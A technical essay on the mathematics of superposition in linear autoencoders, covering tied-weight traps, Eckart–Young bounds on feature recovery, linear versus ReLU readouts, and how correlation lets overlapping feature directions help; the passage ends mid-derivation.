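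### Tied weights can trap training

Baldi and Lu point out that constraints on the weights can create local minima in linear networks, and call it a misconception that these networks never have them. Tying the weights is one such constraint. Golikov and colleagues found that it can cause training to get stuck if the data do not vary in some directions.

The simplest case has two inputs and one hidden unit. The first input has mean 0 and variance 1, and the second is always 0. Let W = [a, c], so the unit has weight a along the data and weight c along the direction without variance. An input (z, 0) gives the hidden value az, and the tied decoder returns (a²z, acz). The first output should be z and the second should be 0, so the average squared error is

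(1 − a²)² + a²c² = 1 + (c² − 2)a² + a⁴.

The best network has a = ±1 and c = 0, with no error. But if c² is greater than 2, any small nonzero a gives a larger error than a = 0. Points with a = 0 and c² greater than 2 are therefore local minima with an error of 1, the same as if the network output nothing.

The weight c adds no error while a is zero, because the hidden value is then always zero. Once a becomes nonzero, the decoder also writes the signal into the second output through c, and that error outweighs the improvement in the first output. Reducing c would reduce this error, but the gradient with respect to c is 2a²c, which vanishes at a = 0. From a = 0.1 and c = 2, gradient descent with small steps drives a to zero while c barely changes. From a = 0.1 and c = 1, it reaches the optimum.

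Separate encoder and decoder weights let the network escape the trap. Let a be the encoder weight along the data, and let b and d be the decoder weights for the first and second outputs. The error is (1 − ab)² + a²d², which equals 1 at a = b = 0. Moving to a small nonzero a and b = ad² changes the error to 1 − a²d² + a⁴d⁴, which is below 1 if d is not zero. The trap is therefore consistent with Baldi and Hornik's result, which concerns separate weights.

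With more hidden units, the condition applies to every direction in the hidden layer. Golikov and colleagues showed that when all the encoder's weights lie along directions without variance, the network is at a local minimum exactly when all eigenvalues of WW^T exceed 2. For one hidden unit, this reduces to c² > 2. They disclose that a language model helped substantially to formulate and prove these results, and say that they checked the proofs themselves. Readers can verify the one-unit case by hand.

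Random starting weights can lead into such a trap. In the limit of a large input and a comparatively narrow hidden layer, the outcome depends on the expected squared length κ of each unit's starting weight vector and on the fraction f of directions in which the training data do not vary. Training gets trapped if κ > 2 and

κ²f²/(κ − 1) > 4.

κ must exceed about 14.9 if half the directions have no variance, but only about 3.5 if 90 percent have none. A common initialization gives each weight a variance of 1/n, so κ is 1 and training escapes. These thresholds describe the limiting equations at late times, but the proof that large finite networks follow those equations covers only fixed stretches of training.

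A training set with fewer examples than inputs always has directions without variance. If the data vary in every direction, tied weights cannot cause this kind of trap. Let r be a unit eigenvector of M = W^T W with eigenvalue g > 0. Changing g alone changes the squared error at the rate −2(1 − g) r^T Σ r. At a critical point this rate must be zero, so either g = 1 or the data have no variance along r. If the data vary in every direction, every nonzero eigenvalue of M must therefore be 1, and M is again an orthogonal projector. The rotations that lead away from the saddles also work with tied weights.

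The toy model of Elhage and colleagues has tied weights, but its features are independent and all vary, so its inputs have variance in every direction. This kind of trap therefore cannot explain why the linear version of the model represents only m features.

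## Why overlapping directions never lower a linear model's error

When Elhage and colleagues trained the linear toy model with 20 features, five hidden dimensions and importances of 0.7^i, it represented the five most important features and ignored the other fifteen. The diagonal entries of the matrix W^T W are the squared lengths |w_i|², and its other entries are the overlaps w_i · w_j. In such a model, W^T W is the identity on the top five features and zero everywhere else. The bias is zero for the represented features and equal to the mean for the rest. The run with 80 features and 20 hidden dimensions gave much the same result.

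The paper also reports that the linear solution does not depend on how sparse the features are, as long as training optimizes it well enough. In a linear network, even a single active feature causes errors, because it leaks into the outputs of overlapping features that are absent. Sparsity does not prevent this leakage, although it makes features less likely to be active together. If each of the 20 features is active with probability 0.001, only about one nonempty input in a hundred contains two or more of them.

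### Feature benefit and interference

Suppose that the bias has taken care of the means, as before, and let y_i be the deviation of feature i from its mean. The error on feature i is

y_i − Σ_j M_ij y_j = (1 − M_ii) y_i − Σ_{j≠i} M_ij y_j.

Squaring this gives products of the form y_j y_k. When j and k differ, the average of the product is a covariance, which is zero for uncorrelated features, so only the squares remain. With tied weights, M_ij is w_i · w_j. If every feature has the same variance v, the average loss is therefore

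L = v Σ_i I_i [(1 − |w_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · w_j)²].

The term (1 − |w_i|²)² is 1 if the network does not represent feature i and 0 if w_i has length 1. Elhage and colleagues call the reduction in this term the feature benefit. The squared overlaps are the error added by interference.

Elhage and colleagues reached this formula by adapting an energy function from Saxe and colleagues, which has a separate encoder vector and decoder vector for each direction in the data. The function penalizes any difference between a target strength and the dot product of a direction's two vectors. It also penalizes any nonzero dot product between vectors of different directions. Setting the target strengths to 1 and making each decoder vector equal to its encoder vector gives the toy model's two terms. The adaptation assumed Gaussian features, but the direct derivation above needs only equal variances and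 zero covariances, so the formula also holds for sparse data.

The activation probability enters the formula only through v. Rarer features interfere less often, but the network also loses less by ignoring them, and the two savings are in exact proportion. Going from p = 1 to p = 0.001 makes v about 250 times smaller and leaves the best W unchanged. (The biases of the ignored features do change, since they equal p/2.)

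For two equally important features in one hidden dimension, with W = [a, c], the formula simplifies to

L/v = (1 − a²)² + (1 − c²)² + 2a²c² = 1 + (1 − a² − c²)².

The loss depends only on a² + c², and its minimum is 1. Both W = [1, 0], which keeps one feature, and W = [1, −1]/√2, which splits evenly between the two, attain this minimum. The code W = [1, −1], which did very well on sparse data with a ReLU, has a loss of 2 here, the same as a network that ignores its input and outputs the two means.

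Sparsity would have to change the balance between the two terms to make overlap worthwhile. It does so in a model that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, solved exactly. Their network has to output a weighted sum of the squares of its input features, using fewer hidden units than features. Each hidden unit squares a linear combination of the features, and the output adds up these squares and a constant. If the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and all their squares count equally in the target, the loss is

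(k − 1) Σ_i (1 − |w_i|²)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²,

where k is the average of x_i⁴. These are the same two terms as in the linear loss, but the weight on the first now depends on the distribution. For Gaussian features, k is 3, so both weights are 2 and the loss is exactly twice the linear one. For features that are zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise uniform on an interval around zero, k is 9/(5p), which grows as the features become sparser.

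At p = 0.1, k is 18. With three features and two hidden units, dropping a feature then gives a loss of 17, while using three directions at 120 degrees to one another, with the best choice of length, gives only 2.8. Interference raises the loss much less than ignoring a feature does. This cannot happen in the linear model because its average error depends only on means and covariances, so it does not involve k and its two terms always have equal weight.

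### A lower bound for every linear map

The formula shows how much error overlap adds, but not that the best network avoids overlap. Elhage and colleagues leave that proof to the reader. A short proof follows from the Eckart–Young theorem and also covers unequal variances and separate decoders.

Any linear network with importances is equivalent to one without importances that reconstructs rescaled features through the same bottleneck. The rescaling multiplies each centred feature and its output by the square root of the feature's importance, so that z_i = √I_i y_i and z'_i = √I_i y'_i. The weighted squared error I_i (y_i − y'_i)² then equals the ordinary squared error (z_i − z'_i)². The matrix that takes z to z' has entries M_ij √(I_i/I_j). It has the same rank as M because it is M with each row and column multiplied by a nonzero factor.

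The rescaled features are still uncorrelated, and z_i has variance I_i v_i. Their principal components are therefore the feature axes themselves, in order of I_i v_i. By the result for unweighted autoencoders, no map of rank m can have a loss below the variance outside the first m components, so

L ≥ the sum of the n − m smallest values of I_i v_i.

A tied network attains this bound by giving the m features with the largest I_i v_i perpendicular directions of length 1 and setting all other columns of W to zero, so overlapping directions can at best equal its error.

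In the experiment with 20 features, the bound is about 17 percent of the loss of a network that outputs only the means. In the experiment with 80 features, it is about 12 percent. Neither figure depends on p.

Sparsity also affects which features take precedence, through the product I_i v_i, when it differs between features. A toy feature with p = 0.1 has about nine times the variance of one with p = 0.01, so the rarer feature must be more than nine times as important to take precedence. Importance alone determines the order only when all features have the same activation probability.

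If the m-th largest value of I_i v_i is strictly larger than the next one, and no value is zero, the best subspace for z is unique, and so is M. M has ones on the diagonal for the top m features and zeros everywhere else. With tied weights, every overlap w_i · w_j is zero. With a separate decoder, the encoder directions of the top features can overlap, because the decoder can undo any invertible mixing of the hidden units. But the encoder columns for the other features must be zero, so the network still represents only m features.

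The full result rests on four premises:

- The network is linear from end to end, with a bias at the output.
- The loss is squared error on every feature, with a fixed weight for each.
- No two features are correlated.
- The m-th largest value of I_i v_i is strictly larger than the (m + 1)-th.

If there is no gap between these two values, the lower bound still holds, but other networks can also attain it. The result does not require the features to be independent, sparse or Gaussian.

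The bias is easy to overlook. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the ReLU model without a bias for two features and one hidden dimension. When the features are dense and both important, he found an optimal solution near w_1 = w_2 = 1/√2, even though the features are uncorrelated. Elhage and colleagues replied that they had not realized this could happen.

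The linear theory explains this. With these weights and nonnegative inputs, the ReLU never receives a negative number, so the network is effectively linear. As in the earlier example with 20 features, a linear network without a bias has the lowest error when it keeps the direction of overall activity, here (1, 1). At p = 1 and equal importances, McGrath's weights give an error of 1/12, while keeping one feature and outputting 0 for the other gives 1/3. With a bias, the network can output ½ for the missing feature, which lowers that 1/3 to 1/12 as well.

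*Some notes on the mathematics of toy autoencoding problems* works through the linear model without a bias and leaves open whether the toy data's matrix of average products can be treated as a multiple of the identity. The same point settles this question. The treatment is only approximate for that matrix, but it is exact for the covariance matrix, which replaces it once a bias is added.

### What happens when the features tie

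Elhage and colleagues suggest in a footnote that readers prove the result by setting the gradient of the loss to zero. For equal importances and variances, this gives the condition

W W^T W = W.

Every eigenvalue of M = W^T W must then be 0 or 1, so M is an orthogonal projector. But M need not be diagonal, so the feature directions may overlap.

When all importances equal 1, every rank-m projector attains the same minimum loss, (n − m)v. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) observe in *The Persian Rug* that the linear model's loss on independent, identically distributed features falls in a straight line as the hidden layer widens. By the formula, each added dimension lowers the loss by v.

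A linear autoencoder with three features and two dimensions can represent two features exactly and drop the third, which gives a total error of 1 in units of v. It could instead assign the features three directions of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. Each feature then keeps its full signal but overlaps the other two, with dot products of −½, so its error is ¼ + ¼ = ½. The total error is 1.5, which is worse than dropping a feature.

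Shortening the directions to a squared length of 2/3 makes the network return only two thirds of each feature's deviation, which adds (1/3)² = 1/9 to that feature's error. The dot products shrink to −1/3, so each feature's overlaps with the other two add another 2/9. Each feature then has an error of 1/3, and the total is 1, the same as the error from dropping one feature.

The same is true of five features in two dimensions. Dropping three features gives an error of 3. Arranging all five as a regular pentagon of directions of length 1 gives an error of 7.5, because each feature's squared overlaps with the others add up to 1.5. Shrinking the directions to a squared length of 2/5 lowers the total error to 3, with each feature contributing 0.36 from shrinkage and 0.24 from interference. The table adds two other symmetrical arrangements.

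| Features and dimensions | Arrangement | Cost of dropping n − m features | Cost with directions of length 1 | Cost with squared lengths m/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1 | Opposite pair | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 in 2 | Triangle | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 4 in 3 | Tetrahedron | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 5 in 2 | Pentagon | 3 | 7.5 | 3 |

The longer directions have a higher loss only because they make the outputs too large. Shi and colleagues show that, when all n directions have length 1 and the decoder is tied, the loss is at least n(n − m)/m, which these arrangements attain. In each arrangement, the nonzero eigenvalues of M are n/m instead of 1. A separate decoder can correct this by multiplying its readouts by m/n, which lowers the loss to n − m without changing the feature directions.

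Many other arrangements have the same loss as the symmetrical ones. Scherlis and colleagues proved that feature directions can have any squared lengths between 0 and 1 that add up to m, with M still a projector. In the linear model with equal values, |w_i|² is then also the R² of feature i. Two hidden dimensions can thus give three features R² values of 1, 1 and 0; 1, ½ and ½; or ⅔ each, all at the same loss. Whether ⅔ counts as recovering a feature depends on the definition of superposition.

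These ties can also make a feature count misleading. Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of features a network has learned by adding up the squared lengths |w_i|². This sum is m for every projector of rank m, so the shrunken pentagon would count as two learned features, although all five features have nonzero directions. Elhage and colleagues do note that when equally important features are dense, the network represents them along arbitrary directions, because nothing favors the feature axes.

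### Training when every arrangement is equally good

In a LessWrong post on squared error in toy models, Linda and Phil encountered these ties in practice. Linda had expected a network to put its features in superposition, but it did not. They then trained small linear autoencoders with separate encoders and decoders and no biases. In most runs, each input had exactly one active feature, and the network had to pass three, four or five features through two hidden dimensions. They repeated each setting five times. With squared error, the feature directions varied widely and followed no clear pattern, and some nearly coincided.

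They also calculated that the triangle and the tetrahedron give exactly the same loss as dropping a feature. From this they conjectured that, with one active feature per input, every encoder that uses all its hidden dimensions has the same loss when its decoder is optimal. They did not have a proof they trusted, but the conjecture is true and has a short proof.

When exactly one of n features is active and has the value 1, the average of x_i² is 1/n and the average of x_i x_j is zero for i ≠ j. The loss is therefore 1/n times the sum of the squared entries of the difference between M and the identity matrix. Every row of M is a combination of the m rows of W. With the best decoder, each row of M is the combination nearest to the corresponding row of the identity, so M is the projector onto the space that the rows of W span. If W has rank m, that space has m dimensions and the loss is (n −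 m)/n, regardless of the lengths and angles of the feature directions.

A random encoder almost always has rank m, so it is already optimal before training, and only the decoder has to improve. Gradient descent still changes both, but the loss does not favor one arrangement of directions over another, which is consistent with the scattered results of the experiment.

Fewer encoders tie for the lowest error when two features are active. With exactly two of five features active and no bias, the matrix of average products has 0.4 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. The direction (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) then has an eigenvalue of 0.8, while every direction perpendicular to it has 0.3. An optimal network must therefore use one of its two hidden dimensions for the first direction, which represents the overall level of activity, but can use the other for any perpendicular direction.

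### How unequal values break the tie

Suppose the three features in two dimensions have equal variances and importances of 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Dropping the third feature gives a weighted error of 0.8. The shrunken triangle has an error of 1/3 on each feature, so its weighted error is (1 + 0.9 + 0.8)/3 = 0.9.

Intermediate arrangements cost more than 0.8 as well. A projector from three dimensions to two discards a single direction. If r is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the error on feature i is r_i² in units of v, and the loss is

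I_1 r_1² + I_2 r_2² + I_3 r_3².

Since the squares of r's entries add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the importances. It is smallest only when r points along the axis of the least important feature, so even a small overlap increases the loss. For example, tilting r by 10 degrees toward the second feature raises the loss from 0.8 to 0.803, which is less than half a percent.

So the claim that a linear model never superposes uncorrelated features means that doing so never lowers its error. The best network is guaranteed not to superpose them only when there is a gap between the m-th and (m + 1)-th values of I_i v_i. When several features tie at that boundary, features with larger values still get their own dimensions and features with smaller values get none, but the tied features may share the remaining dimensions.

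Tied weights restrict this sharing further. Suppose one feature has importance 1 and variance 2 and another has importance 2 and variance 1, so I_i v_i is 2 for both. A network with one hidden dimension and a separate decoder can mix the two features without raising the error, but only if M_12 is twice M_21. A tied decoder makes M symmetric, so the network can reach the minimum error only by keeping one feature and dropping the other.

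A narrow gap also slows training. For two features with equal variance v and importances I_1 > I_2, and a single hidden dimension with W = [cos θ, sin θ], the loss is v(I_1 sin²θ + I_2 cos²θ). Under gradient descent with small steps, W keeps its length and tan θ shrinks exponentially at the rate 2v(I_1 − I_2), so the overlap disappears slowly if the importances are close or the features are sparse. At a fixed learning rate, it takes about 250 times as long at p = 0.001 as at p = 1.

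This helps explain why Elhage and colleagues add the condition that training optimizes the linear model well enough. If training stops early, the network can retain overlaps that the best network would not have. Readers can try the sparse case in *Toy Model of Superposition*, a browser version of the experiment with a preset for the linear model at p = 0.001. Its optimizer, AdamW, adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients, which offsets much of the slowdown from sparsity.

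## Why a linear readout cannot filter interference

Overlap between feature directions does not help a linear autoencoder that learns its own directions. But when the directions are already fixed, as when a researcher reads features out of an already trained network, only the readout can be chosen. If there are at most m features and their directions are linearly independent, a linear readout can cancel all the interference, even when the directions overlap. With more than m features, a linear readout can reduce the interference only by losing some signal. A single ReLU can sometimes remove the interference and keep the signal.

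### Scaling instead of filtering

Suppose a readout returns 1 when its own feature is active and 0.1 when only an overlapping feature is active. A filter should turn the 0.1 into 0 and leave the 1 unchanged. Multiplying by a constant can't do both, because the only constant that leaves 1 unchanged also leaves 0.1 unchanged.

Adding a constant to the readout only moves the error to inputs where neither feature is active, which is most of them if the features are sparse. The straight line that maps 0.1 to 0 and 1 to 1 maps 0 to about −0.11. Applying a ReLU to the result would turn the −0.11 into 0 and remove this error. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, call the ReLU essential to the toy model because it suppresses small interference in this way.

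Every hidden value is a weighted sum of the features, so a linear readout that combines several hidden values is also a weighted sum of the features. Feature j therefore adds a fixed multiple of x_j to the readout of feature i, whether or not feature i is active. Different readout weights change the multiple, but they cannot make it depend on the input.

A linear readout can still lower its average error by scaling everything down. Suppose it returns the deviation y_i, which has variance v, plus uncorrelated interference with variance s. Multiplying the readout by c gives an average squared error of

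(1 − c)² v + c² s,

where the first term is lost signal and the second is remaining interference. The best choice is c = v/(v + s), and R² is then also v/(v + s). For the regular pentagon with directions of length 1, s is 1.5v, so the best multiple and the R² are both 0.4.

### Overlap without interference

A decoder that isn't tied can read feature i along a different direction from w_i. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature a separate vector for reading. If r_i is the vector that reads feature i, the readout is

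r_i · h = (r_i · w_1) x_1 + … + (r_i · w_n) x_n.

The interference from feature j depends on r_i · w_j, whereas the overlap between the two feature directions is w_i · w_j. The two are equal only when r_i = w_i.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, "cat" and "happy", whose directions are not perpendicular. The vector that reads each feature is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both readouts are exact.

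For example, let w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0.6, 0.8), so their overlap is 0.6. The tied readout of feature 1 is x_1 + 0.6 x_2. The vector r_1 = (1, −0.75) returns x_1 alone, because its dot product with w_2 is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and r_2 = (0, 1.25) returns x_2 alone. The second hidden value is 0.8 x_2, so r_1 subtracts 0.75 times that value to remove the 0.6 x_2 that feature 2 added to the first. This works for all feature values, sparse or dense.

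The same method works for up to m features if their directions are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. When there are exactly m features, their directions are the columns of an invertible matrix, and the rows of its inverse are the required readout vectors.

Exact cancellation amplifies any noise in the hidden layer. In the example, r_1 has length 1.25, so it multiplies the noise variance by about 1.56. For two directions of length 1 at an angle θ, the factor is 1/sin²θ, which is about 33 at 10 degrees. The autoencoders considered here have no noise, so even nearly parallel directions cause no error as long as they are linearly independent.

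Garg and colleagues start from nearly perpendicular vectors, then add a multiple of one shared vector to every feature direction w_i and a multiple of another to every readout vector r_i. Suppose all of these vectors, including the two shared ones, are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, and both multiples are 3. Any two feature directions then have a cosine of 0.9, so they point in similar directions, and each readout vector has a cosine of only 0.1 with the direction it reads. Yet there is no interference, because r_i · w_i is 1 and every r_i · w_j with j ≠ i is 0.

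This construction needs long vectors. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readouts are accurate, then each readout vector nearly coincides with its feature direction, and the directions of different features are nearly perpendicular.

### More features than dimensions

Exact cancellation of everything fails once there are more than m features, because m dimensions cannot hold more than m linearly independent directions. Three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, add up to zero. For any readout vector r, therefore,

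r · w_1 + r · w_2 + r · w_3 = 0.

If r returns the full signal of feature 1, the first term is 1, so the other two must add up to −1. The tied readout gives −½ to each of the other features. Another readout could cancel feature 3 completely, but it would then multiply feature 2 by −1, and a readout that cancels both features also cancels the signal of feature 1.

When a feature's direction is a weighted sum of the others' directions, any vector perpendicular to all the others is also perpendicular to it. Some features may still be free of interference. In three dimensions, for example, one feature can have a dimension to itself while three others share the plane perpendicular to it.

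At most m features can escape interference in this way, and if m of them do, all the others must have zero directions. A readout's multiples for the n features form a weighted sum of the rows of W. For an exact readout of feature i, this sum has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W span at most m dimensions, so the sums for m exact readouts span the same space as the rows. Every row of W must then have zeros in the positions of the remaining features.

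### The total R² of a linear readout

A linear readout can still partly recover a feature with interference, giving an R² between 0 and 1. If the features are uncorrelated, the R² values of their best linear readouts add up to at most m.

Divide each deviation y_i by its standard deviation to get z_i, which has variance 1. To leave the hidden layer unchanged, multiply column i of W by the same standard deviation, and call the new matrix B. Apart from a constant that accounts for the means, a readout with vector r then returns a_1 z_1 + … + a_n z_n, where a = B^T r. Because the features are uncorrelated, its average squared error on z_i is

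(1 − a_i)² + Σ_{j≠i} a_j² = |e_i − a|²,

where e_i is the unit vector along axis i. As r varies, a can be any point in the space that the rows of B span. Let P be the orthogonal projector onto this space. The best a is the nearest point, P e_i, so by Pythagoras the error is 1 − |P e_i|². R² is therefore |P e_i|², which equals the diagonal entry P_ii. Adding over all the features gives

R²_1 + … + R²_n = tr P = rank of W ≤ m,

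provided that every feature varies.

Each readout in this calculation is optimal for its own feature, so the limit also covers linear readouts trained separately. The limit does not depend on the activation probabilities, the importances or how the encoder was trained. Overlap changes each feature's share of the total R² but cannot raise the total. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues give a ReLU model 400 identical, independent features and 30 hidden dimensions. The best linear readouts of its hidden layer would have an average R² of at most 30/400, or 0.075, however sparse the features were.

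The limit also explains a regularity that Elhage and colleagues observed. To measure what fraction of a dimension each feature gets, they define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |w_i|² / Σ_j (ŵ_i · w_j)²,

where ŵ_i is w_i scaled to length 1 and the sum includes j = i. In trained ReLU models, these values cluster at fractions such as ½ for opposite pairs, ⅔ for triangles and ⅖ for pentagons. They also seem to add up to m when the features are packed efficiently. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, D_i equals v/(v + s), the R² of the tied readout after the best rescaling. Since no linear readout can have a higher R² than the best one, the dimensionalities cannot add up to more than m. Scherlis and colleagues also proved this bound.

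A similar limit applies to mobile radio, where many users transmit to a base station at the same time. *Linear Multiuser Receivers* (Tse and Hanly, 1999) analyzes a system in which each user multiplies a symbol by a separate sequence of numbers, and the station receives the sum of these vectors plus noise. The conventional receiver estimates each user's symbol by projecting the received vector onto that user's sequence, as a tied decoder would. Tse and Hanly compare it with a receiver that cancels the other users exactly and with one that minimizes the squared error. For large systems with random sequences, they prove that all users can reach their target signal-to-interference ratios if and only if their "effective bandwidths" add up to less than the number of dimensions. A user's effective bandwidth depends only on that user's target and the type of receiver.

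In the output of the best linear readout, the ratio of signal variance to interference variance is R²/(1 − R²). A feature with a target ratio of 9 therefore needs an R² of 0.9, which adds 0.9 to the R² total and so uses up 0.9 of a dimension.

The limit of m applies to average squared error and uncorrelated features. Correlation can raise the total, because other features then carry information about the one being read. Linear readouts can also read many more than m sparse features if any error below a fixed tolerance counts as success. Garg and colleagues prove this for all sparse inputs, and *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) proves that it holds with high probability in a narrower layer.

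### Two features in one dimension

With two features and one hidden dimension, we can compare a linear readout with a ReLU exactly. Let the features be independent and follow the toy model's distribution, and let W = [1, −1], so h = x_1 − x_2.

For a linear readout of feature 1, the interference has the same variance as the signal, so the best coefficient on h is ½. Adding constants to account for the means gives the best readouts, p/2 + h/2 for feature 1 and p/2 − h/2 for feature 2. Each has an R² of ½ at every p, and together they add up to the total of 1. The total squared error is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for a network that stores one feature and outputs the mean for the other.

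Now let the decoder output ReLU(h) for feature 1 and ReLU(−h) for feature 2, without a bias. As before, the outputs are wrong only when both features are active, and each is then too small by the smaller of the two values. The probability that both values exceed t is (1 − t)², so the average square of the smaller value is the integral of 2t(1 − t)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/6. Both features have this error, and they are active together with probability p², so the total is

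2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

Each feature's R² is 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p).

| Activation probability p | Total error, best linear readouts | Total error, ReLU | R² per feature, linear | R² per feature, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 | 0.5 | 0.995 |
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 | 0.5 | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 | 0.5 | 0.946 |
| 0.3 | 0.0775 | 0.0300 | 0.5 | 0.806 |
| 4/7 | 0.1088 | 0.1088 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
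| 1 | 0.0833 | 0.3333 | 0.5 | −1 |

At p = 0.05, the two R² values with the ReLU add up to about 1.95, although the hidden layer has only one dimension. The opposite pair's advantage over dropping a feature disappears at p = 4/7, and above that the pair does worse. A network with a ReLU at the output can still drop a feature with no more error than a linear network. It sets W = [1, 0] and outputs p/2 for the second feature, and the ReLU changes neither output because neither is ever negative.

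The two decoders also need feature directions of different lengths when the weights are tied. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that a network that filters interference keeps each represented feature's direction at a length of about 1 to preserve the signal. The squared lengths for W = [1, −1] sum to 2, the number of represented features, whereas in an optimal tied linear autoencoder they sum to m, which is 1 here.

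Shi and colleagues analyze the same pair with features that are either 0 or 1. The best linear R² is again ½ at every p. With the ReLU, R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), or 0.947 at p = 0.05. This R² is lower than for uniform values because two active features cancel completely, making both outputs wrong by 1, whereas two uniform values usually cancel only in part.

In Shi and colleagues' example, the opposite pair with a ReLU beats dropping a feature when p is below ½. This threshold assumes the network outputs 0 for the dropped feature, which gives an error of p, compared with 2p² for the opposite pair. They note that outputting the mean instead, as a network with a bias can, would reduce the error for the dropped feature. That error would then be p − p², and the threshold would fall to ⅓.

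Prieto and colleagues call superposition nonlinear when some decoder reaches a chosen R² for a feature but no linear decoder does. The ReLU reaches an R² of 0.9 for uniform values when p is at most about 0.17, and for 0/1 features when p is at most about 0.09. Shi and colleagues conclude from such cases that a low score for a linear readout does not show that a feature is missing from the hidden layer.

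### Why sparsity helps only the ReLU

Suppose only feature 1 is active, with value t. Apart from their constant terms, the linear readouts return t/2 for feature 1 and −t/2 for feature 2, so both are wrong even though the features are not active at the same time. The ReLU decoder makes no error on this input.

At p = 0.05, about 85 percent of the linear readouts' squared error comes from inputs with exactly one active feature. Inputs with two active features contribute about 8 percent, and empty inputs about 7 percent. All of the ReLU decoder's error comes from inputs with two active features.

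As p falls, linear interference and signal become rarer at the same rate, as in the linear toy model, so the linear R² stays at ½. But halving p makes collisions four times rarer, because a collision requires two independent features to be active at once. The ReLU's error is therefore proportional to p². The variance of the features is nearly proportional to p, so the unexplained share of the variance shrinks toward zero.

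Elhage and colleagues analyze the ReLU model in a similar way, by splitting its loss according to how many features are active. As the features become sparser, inputs with at most one active feature dominate the loss. Inputs with no active features add to the loss only when biases are positive, so the feature directions affect the loss mainly through inputs with one active feature. On those inputs, the ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so it adds nothing to the loss. This explains why the trained models tend to learn feature directions with negative overlaps.

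The ReLU in the two-feature example also depends on the features never being negative. The sign of h then shows which feature is larger and, if only one is active, which one it is. If features could be negative, x_1 = −1 alone and x_2 = 1 alone would produce the same h. If the features are independent, identically distributed and symmetric about zero, no decoder can beat the linear one. In that case x_1 and −x_2 have the same distribution and add up to h, so the best estimate of each is h/2 and R² is at most ½, however sparse the features are.

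With more hidden dimensions, nonlinear decoders can help with symmetric features as well, because the interference from one active feature can be much smaller than its signal. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) study networks with tied weights and no bias on data of this kind. They show that a linear network can lower the total error by at most pμ_2 per hidden dimension, or pμ_2 m in total, however the features overlap, where μ_2 is the average square of an active feature's value. If the decoder cubes its outputs, which shrinks small values far more than large ones, the reduction can grow in proportion to pm³ when m is large, p is below about 1/m³ and there are more than m³ features.

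## Correlated features: when overlap helps a linear model

The limit of m on the total R² of linear readouts holds only for uncorrelated features. If two features tend to be high together, a readout of the first that also picks up some of the second can be more accurate than one that does not. Overlap between feature directions can therefore lower the error even in a network without a ReLU.

### The eigenvalue limit

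Let z_i again be the deviation of feature i from its mean, scaled to variance 1. The covariance matrix of the z_i is the correlation matrix of the original features, with 1s on the diagonal and the pairwise correlations elsewhere. From here on, λ_1 ≥ … ≥ λ_n are its eigenvalues, and they add up to n.

Now take the best linear readout of every feature from the same hidden layer. Together, the n readouts act as a linear decoder, so they form a linear autoencoder for z with the encoder. Its total squared error is (1 − R²_1) + … + (1 − R²_n). By the Eckart–Young theorem, this error cannot be less than λ_(m+1) + … + λ_n, so

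R²_1 + … + R²_n ≤ λ_1 + … + λ_m.

An encoder that keeps the first m principal components of z reaches the limit. Hotelling gave an equivalent result in 1933, alongside his original derivation of principal component analysis.

If the features are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the limit on total R² is m. Any correlation, positive or negative, raises the limit, because the eigenvalues average 1 and the m largest must average more. The earlier pair with correlation 0.8 has eigenvalues 1.8 and 0.2, so one hidden dimension can give each feature an R² of 0.9. Weak correlations also add up across many features. If 20 features have pairwise correlations of 0.1, the largest eigenvalue is 2.9 and the others are 0.9, so five dimensions can reach a total R² of 6.5 instead of 5.

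A linear model can recover negatively correlated features perfectly. Suppose exactly one of three equally likely features is active in each input, always with the value 1. Their pairwise correlations are −½ and the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so two dimensions can reach the full total of 3, as the triangle of vectors with squared length 2/3 does. For the input (1, 0, 0), its tied decoder returns (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and adding a bias of 1/3 to each output gives (1, 0, 0). Linda and Phil's networks had no biases, so they could not make this correction.

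The limit applies to R², which treats all features equally, whereas squared error gives more weight to features that vary more. If the features in the correlated pair had variances of 100 and 1, training on squared error would keep a direction close to the first feature's axis. The R² values would be almost 1 and about 0.64, for a total of about 1.64 instead of 1.8. In a network with a separate decoder, setting each importance to 1/v_i would bring both R² values back to 0.9.

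### Interference that reinforces the signal

Let u_i be the interference in the output for feature i, measured from its mean. The average squared error on that feature is

(1 − M_ii)² v_i − 2(1 − M_ii) Cov(y_i, u_i) + Var(u_i).

When features are uncorrelated, the covariance in the middle term is zero, so interference can only add error. If M_ii is less than 1 and the interference tends to be high when the feature is high, the middle term lowers the error.

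In the pair with correlation 0.8, the output for feature 1 is (x_1 + x_2)/2. The network returns only half of feature 1 directly, which would leave an error of 0.25 without interference. The interference x_2/2 has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance of 0.4 with x_1, so the error falls to 0.25 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.1. Interference reduces the error here only because the feature directions are shorter than 1. With a tied decoder and directions of length 1, the network already returns each feature in full, so interference cannot reduce the error.

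Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. In an optimal linear autoencoder, M is an orthogonal projector P, and the interference is

u_i = (1 − P_ii) y_i − e_i,

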